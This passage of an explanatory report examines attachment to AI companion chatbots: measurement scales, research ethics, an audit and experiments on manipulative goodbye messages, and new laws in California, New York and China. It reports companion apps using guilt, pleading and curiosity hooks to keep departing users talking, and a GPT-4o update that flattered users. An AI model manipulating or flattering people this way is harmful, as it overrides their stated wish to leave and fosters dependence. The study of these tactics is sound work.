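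The LLM-D12 has a different problem, because its relationship part includes the statement that AI "adds to my social life". A shy student who sees more of her friends thanks to a chatbot's advice could score higher for dependency, even though the chatbot hasn't crowded out other people.

Milton and colleagues found that existing dependence scales didn't match people's own use of the word. Even participants who considered themselves dependent scored on the "disagree" side overall. Both they and the other participants typically gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access. This shows why researchers shouldn't just ask people whether they are dependent, but it doesn't show that the scales miss emotional dependence. Only five of the 74 participants used AI for companionship, and most of the reliance participants described was for schoolwork, information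 and decisions.

A scale can be reliable on one day without being suitable for a three-year study. The HAABI has an internal consistency of 0.905 out of a maximum of 1, and EHARS scored 0.82 in *Beyond Overlap*. These figures mean that people answered related statements in similar ways at a single sitting. For a long study, researchers also need to know whether scores stay much the same over an uneventful fortnight, and whether people interpret the statements in the same way years later. The statement "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI" may mean something different once the AI can read a person's calendar.

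The most useful test of a scale would be whether its scores predict what people do later, such as grieving after an update or returning after a break. Chen and colleagues surveyed people only once and call for studies that follow people over time. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) does not include a conventional test of prediction for a scale of companionship quality, because it wasn't yet known what the scores should predict. It is hard to find evidence that any current scale can track attachment to AI over several years.

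For now, the best starting point may be the scale in *What makes you attached to social companion AI?* (Hu, Lan and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues describe it as covering all four functions of attachment. The HAABI has no statement about whether the AI gives people confidence to go out and do things, so it can't measure whether the AI serves as a secure base. Researchers should add direct questions about dependence to whichever scale they choose, such as whether someone has tried to cut down and failed.

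### The cost to participants

Detailed logs would help, but conversations with a companion can be extremely private. In the four-week trial, people's comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions of the AI, including the cold ones. Users also talk about partners, children and friends who never agreed to be studied.

Requiring transcripts could also make the results worse, because people with the most to hide may have the strongest attachments, and the study could miss them. In the earlier Character.AI survey, only about 21 per cent of participants provided their chat histories. A multi-year study could rely mostly on the times at which people opened and closed the app, which a phone could reduce to daily totals before sending them to the researchers. Usage data can still be revealing, since it can show who is awake and perhaps lonely at four in the morning,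 so participants should be able to see and delete it. Researchers could make a separate, optional request for transcripts.

Testing attachment by taking a companion away raises a harder problem, because the test is most informative for the users it is most likely to hurt. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 users, and 33 described negative reactions to their AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory. One compared it to losing a close friend. The sample consisted of people who already had emotional relationships with AI, but those are the people a study of attachment would need.

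A week's break seems justifiable if participants know about it in advance, can end it at any time and get the same companion back with its memory intact. Researchers should not recruit people who are suicidal or who rely on the companion to get through a crisis. Excluding them would make the study underestimate the most severe distress, but that is acceptable. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, weekly information about support and a full explanation at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, but none of them had used the AI for more than a month.

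Permanently removing a companion is much harder to defend, and researchers may not need to do it. Over three years, a company will probably change or retire at least one of the companions in the study, and the regular surveys already under way would record how its users reacted.

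## Designing companions that do not engineer dependence

A multi-year study could show that people stayed attached to a companion without showing that the attachment helped them. The 90-year-old in Osaka wanted to keep a robot that told her the date and the weather each morning because it gave her day a rhythm. Someone else might keep a companion for just as long because it pleads with him whenever he tries to leave. A survey that measured only how attached they felt could give both the same score.

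One way to tell whether an attachment depends on features that make leaving hard, such as a companion's pleas to stay, is to remove them and see what happens. If users keep talking to the companion as often and as gladly as before, the bond probably didn't depend on the pleading. If they drift away within two weeks and don't miss it, the pleading was probably what kept them. Companies could run this test easily, since they often compare versions of an app by giving them to random groups of users. Some companions will turn out to both comfort users who are upset and make them feel guilty for going to bed.

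### Six apps at the moment of goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. The researchers checked 200 replies from each app for emotional manipulation.

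"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" reports that manipulative tactics appeared in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies to users' goodbyes, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.AI's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. Flourish never used them. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 per cent. De Freitas later described the study as an audit of five platforms that all used these tactics, leaving out Flourish.

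The audit can't show that anyone at these companies planned the tactics. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive because users want that story. Asking "You're leaving already?" is also less odd after four exchanges than after an hour. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without using these tactics. It is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. That may be why it behaved differently, but one app is too few to tell.

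In three sets of chat data, people said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations. If 37 per cent of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, roughly 4 to 9 per cent of all conversations would contain one. The most engaged users would see more of these replies, because people were more likely to say goodbye after a long exchange.

### Eighty-two more seconds

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated whether they would consider giving up the app. Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, so the shares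 below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
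| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Acts as if the user may not leave | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The most effective message, a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, kept people an average of 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. The paper reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. People who got the hint sent far more messages (3.6 on average, against 0.23), mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. Time spent increased less, by about sixfold.

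Curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics, as when someone told Jessie off for being creepy. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75 per cent, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in about 43 per cent the user was polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious but did not change how much they expected to enjoy carrying on, a small, brief example of wanting without liking.

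People who read the needy or coercive messages were much more inclined to quit, which gives companies a reason to drop these cruder tactics. But people who read the hint were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral farewell. Competition between apps may therefore eliminate messages like "Please don't leave, I need you!" while the most effective tactic remains.

These results do not show that manipulative goodbyes make people dependent, because each person said goodbye only once, to a chatbot they had just met. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but its effect could differ after a year. Someone who hears the same hint every night may learn to ignore it. Guilt had no detectable effect on these new users, but it might matter much more to someone who has confided in a companion for months.

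### Changing how a companion talks

A neutral goodbye is the design change with the best support. The experiments show that people leave sooner when they get one, and Flourish shows that an app can provide one. It also doesn't stop anyone who wants to keep talking.

Reducing a companion's warmth is harder to get right. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect on attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a company that made a very warm companion less warm could make it more appealing. People would probably become less attached to a cold companion, but there is no sign that it would improve their wellbeing. It might make more sense to keep the sympathy and cut the flattery and the claims to have feelings, though the trial didn't test these traits separately.

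Companies could also change what they train their models to achieve. If a company trains a model on people's ratings of single replies, the model may learn to please them in the moment. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The trial by Kirk and colleagues points to the same problem, because the warm AI's lead in enjoyment was largest after the first conversation.

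Training a companion on long-term outcomes could go wrong too. If a company trained it to keep people subscribed for a year, the training would reward guilt appeals as readily as good advice, provided they worked. A better approach, so far only a proposal, would be to ask users after six months whether they are glad of the time they spent and whether they have tried to cut down. This would be slow, and the company might already have replaced the model by the time the answers came in.

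### Breaks, and other people

A break reminder is easy to build and for a regulator to check, but it would probably miss many dependent users. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, these users stood out for frequent use, not long sessions. A man who opens an app 20 times a day for five minutes each time would never see a reminder that appears after three hours.

Reminders that a companion is not human seem even less likely to help, because most users already know that. Soulmate's users knew it and still grieved. Reminders might help a young child or someone losing touch with reality, but they don't address ordinary attachment.

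Prompts to contact a friend have a better rationale, since the year-long Character.AI study linked heavier use to less time with other people. But a prompt could easily feel like a rejection if it came while someone was confiding in the companion. Practical help may work better, such as helping users prepare for difficult conversations, as in the experiment from Dunn's laboratory. However, help with one conversation is only indirect evidence that a companion could improve someone's social life over a year.

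Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to work out when a chatbot should intervene. They are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Eventually, they hope to alert users to an unhealthy relationship or change how the chatbot responds. Court cases can show how a relationship went wrong, but not how many others began the same way and did no harm, so a warning system based on them could interrupt many people who were fine.

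### Ending a companion gently

De Freitas includes abrupt updates among the features companies should remove. The best evidence for gentler endings comes from people who imagined their companion turning cold. They expected to mourn less if they could go back to the old version.

Advance notice and export are plausible but less well tested. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it's unclear whether two months would have made the loss easier or just given people longer to dread it. A company could test this by randomly assigning users different amounts of notice. Export can't do much for people who believe the companion and the model are the same thing.

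A failing company may have no money to run its servers for a farewell period. Families with a Moxie robot needed Embodied to have planned for this before it got into trouble, for example by setting aside money for a few months of service or making software that could run without the company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI noticed early signs of attachment before most people had used GPT-4o. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes the company's August 2024 safety report, which describes testers telling the model things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed benign but wanted to know how they might develop over longer periods. It also suggested that users might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

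In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be around a million people. A weekly figure can't show how long anyone's attachment lasts, because it may count different people each week. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

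Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in June 2025 that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9 per cent of conversations, and companionship or roleplay in less than 0.5 per cent. These figures describe what people talk about, so they could miss someone who relies heavily on Claude but rarely calls it a companion. In a January 2026 document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It wants Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of support.

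That is a good standard, but a single conversation rarely shows whether someone meets it. A woman might say in March that she is happy to talk to Claude every evening and regret it by December. To check, a company would have to ask the same people again months later and publish the results.

### Is attachment itself the problem?

De Freitas argues that attachment "can be beneficial" and that companies should stop exploiting it. On this view, it is acceptable for a companion to be always available, understanding and quick to validate people's feelings, so long as it doesn't pretend to suffer when they leave. This fits the evidence on goodbyes well. But constant availability and validation could also lead to dependence, even on a companion that never tries to stop people leaving.

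Critics of designing for engagement would go further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes an advocacy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which objects that many chatbots are built to maximise engagement. It also quotes Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who fear that companions which give users whatever they want will weaken users' ability to deal with humans, who have wishes of their own. If they are right, making a chatbot's goodbyes polite would help little, because the harm comes from the hours of conversation beforehand. The longer studies give this fear some support, but the average links they found between chatbot use and loneliness or reduced social contact were small.

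Other people think adults should be free to form these bonds. In many #keep4o posts, users appealed to their rights and did not want a company to decide which attachments were good for them. Mahari and Pataranutaporn question whether someone can meaningfully consent when the alternative may be having nobody at all. Their concern supports offering lonely people better alternatives, but it is a poor reason to take away the companions they have. Respect for people's choices is also a reason not to manipulate them when they say goodbye, since most of those who stayed to answer Jessie were still saying they wanted to go.

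In dementia care, the danger may be that a resident loses a companion too soon. If staff stop bringing out PARO, a robotic seal, a resident loses it however much she likes it, and she may not be able to tell anyone that she misses it. A time limit would not help her, but it would help if the home made someone responsible for the seal and stopped using it only after checking whether she still responded to it.

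### Companion chatbots and the law

California and New York have each passed two laws on companion chatbots, and China has introduced national rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law applies only to systems with a "natural language interface", so it excludes PARO but might cover a talking robot such as RoBoHoN.

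California's second law, known as Adam's Law, applies to users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. New York's second law also protects minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) contains the text.

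| Rules | Whom they cover | Parts closest to attachment and dependence | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, first law | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Plan for responding to suicidal users; break reminder every three hours for minors | January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | Limits on time and memory; ban on encouraging emotional reliance | Main duties July 2027 |
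| New York, first law | All users | Plan for responding to suicidal users; notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | November 2025 |
| New York, second law | Under-18s | Ban on relationship claims, emotional appeals and remembering personal matters | January 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures | Users of services offering sustained emotional interaction | Detection of distress; limits on excessive use | July 2026 |

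Adam's Law is the most detailed. By default, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off notifications and memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

The law also deletes the three-hour break reminder for minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it seems to take effect in January 2027, six months before the new limits. Unless another law covers those six months, children in California will have neither protection during that time.

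New York's second law comes closest to banning companionship for minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it has a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. Companies must check users' ages before offering these features to anyone, and they face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Adults who pass the check can still have a companion that does all of these things. For adults, the state's first law requires only that companies have a plan for suicidal users and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025; Counsel Stack, *Notifications*, 2026).

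California has considered tighter limits on companion chatbots but not adopted them. An earlier version of the state's first law on them would have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a state Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The final law contains neither rule. In 2025 Governor Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, saying that it might lead to a total ban and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely.

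China's rules require companies to detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and limit excessive use, according to Xinhua (2026), the state news agency. Unlike the newer American laws, they also cover adults. The December 2025 draft called for a prompt to take a break after two hours, an easy way to leave, and responsible handling of shutdowns, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final rules may differ on these points.

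### Rules for a session and rules for a year

Most of these rules concern a single conversation or a single day. A child in California could talk to a chatbot for two hours every day, or 730 hours a year, without passing the default limit. A daily limit does at least catch someone who opens the app repeatedly, which a three-hour reminder doesn't.

The restrictions on memory are the main exception. New York forbids a chatbot to use personal matters a minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. That should make it harder for a shared history to build up over months. The rule is bold, given the weak evidence so far that memory strengthens attachment, and it could also do harm. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that classmates are bullying her, the chatbot can't use that on Tuesday to ask how school went or suggest that she talk to a teacher. California's law makes an exception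 for information needed to keep a child safe.

California also requires companies to report once a year, starting in July 2027, but only on how they handle suicidal users and how often they refer people to crisis services. Under Adam's Law, large companies will need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditors will check whether a company has followed the rules, but they don't have to find out whether children who have used a chatbot for two years have become more dependent on it.

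None of the four American laws requires a company to give notice before it retires a companion, or to let users take their chat history with them. Enforcement could even cause a sudden loss, since Levy reports that New York's penalties can include shutting down a chatbot. In China, rules meant to prevent dependence seem to have led providers to withdraw companions, leaving some users grieving for them.

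A rule on long-term use could build on the reports that California already requires. Companies could survey a random sample of new users after one month, six months and a year, and report how many had tried to cut down and failed, or were seeing less of their friends. The surveys would have to include people who had stopped using the companion. Regulators could also require companies to give users notice before removing a companion, unless it was putting people in danger.
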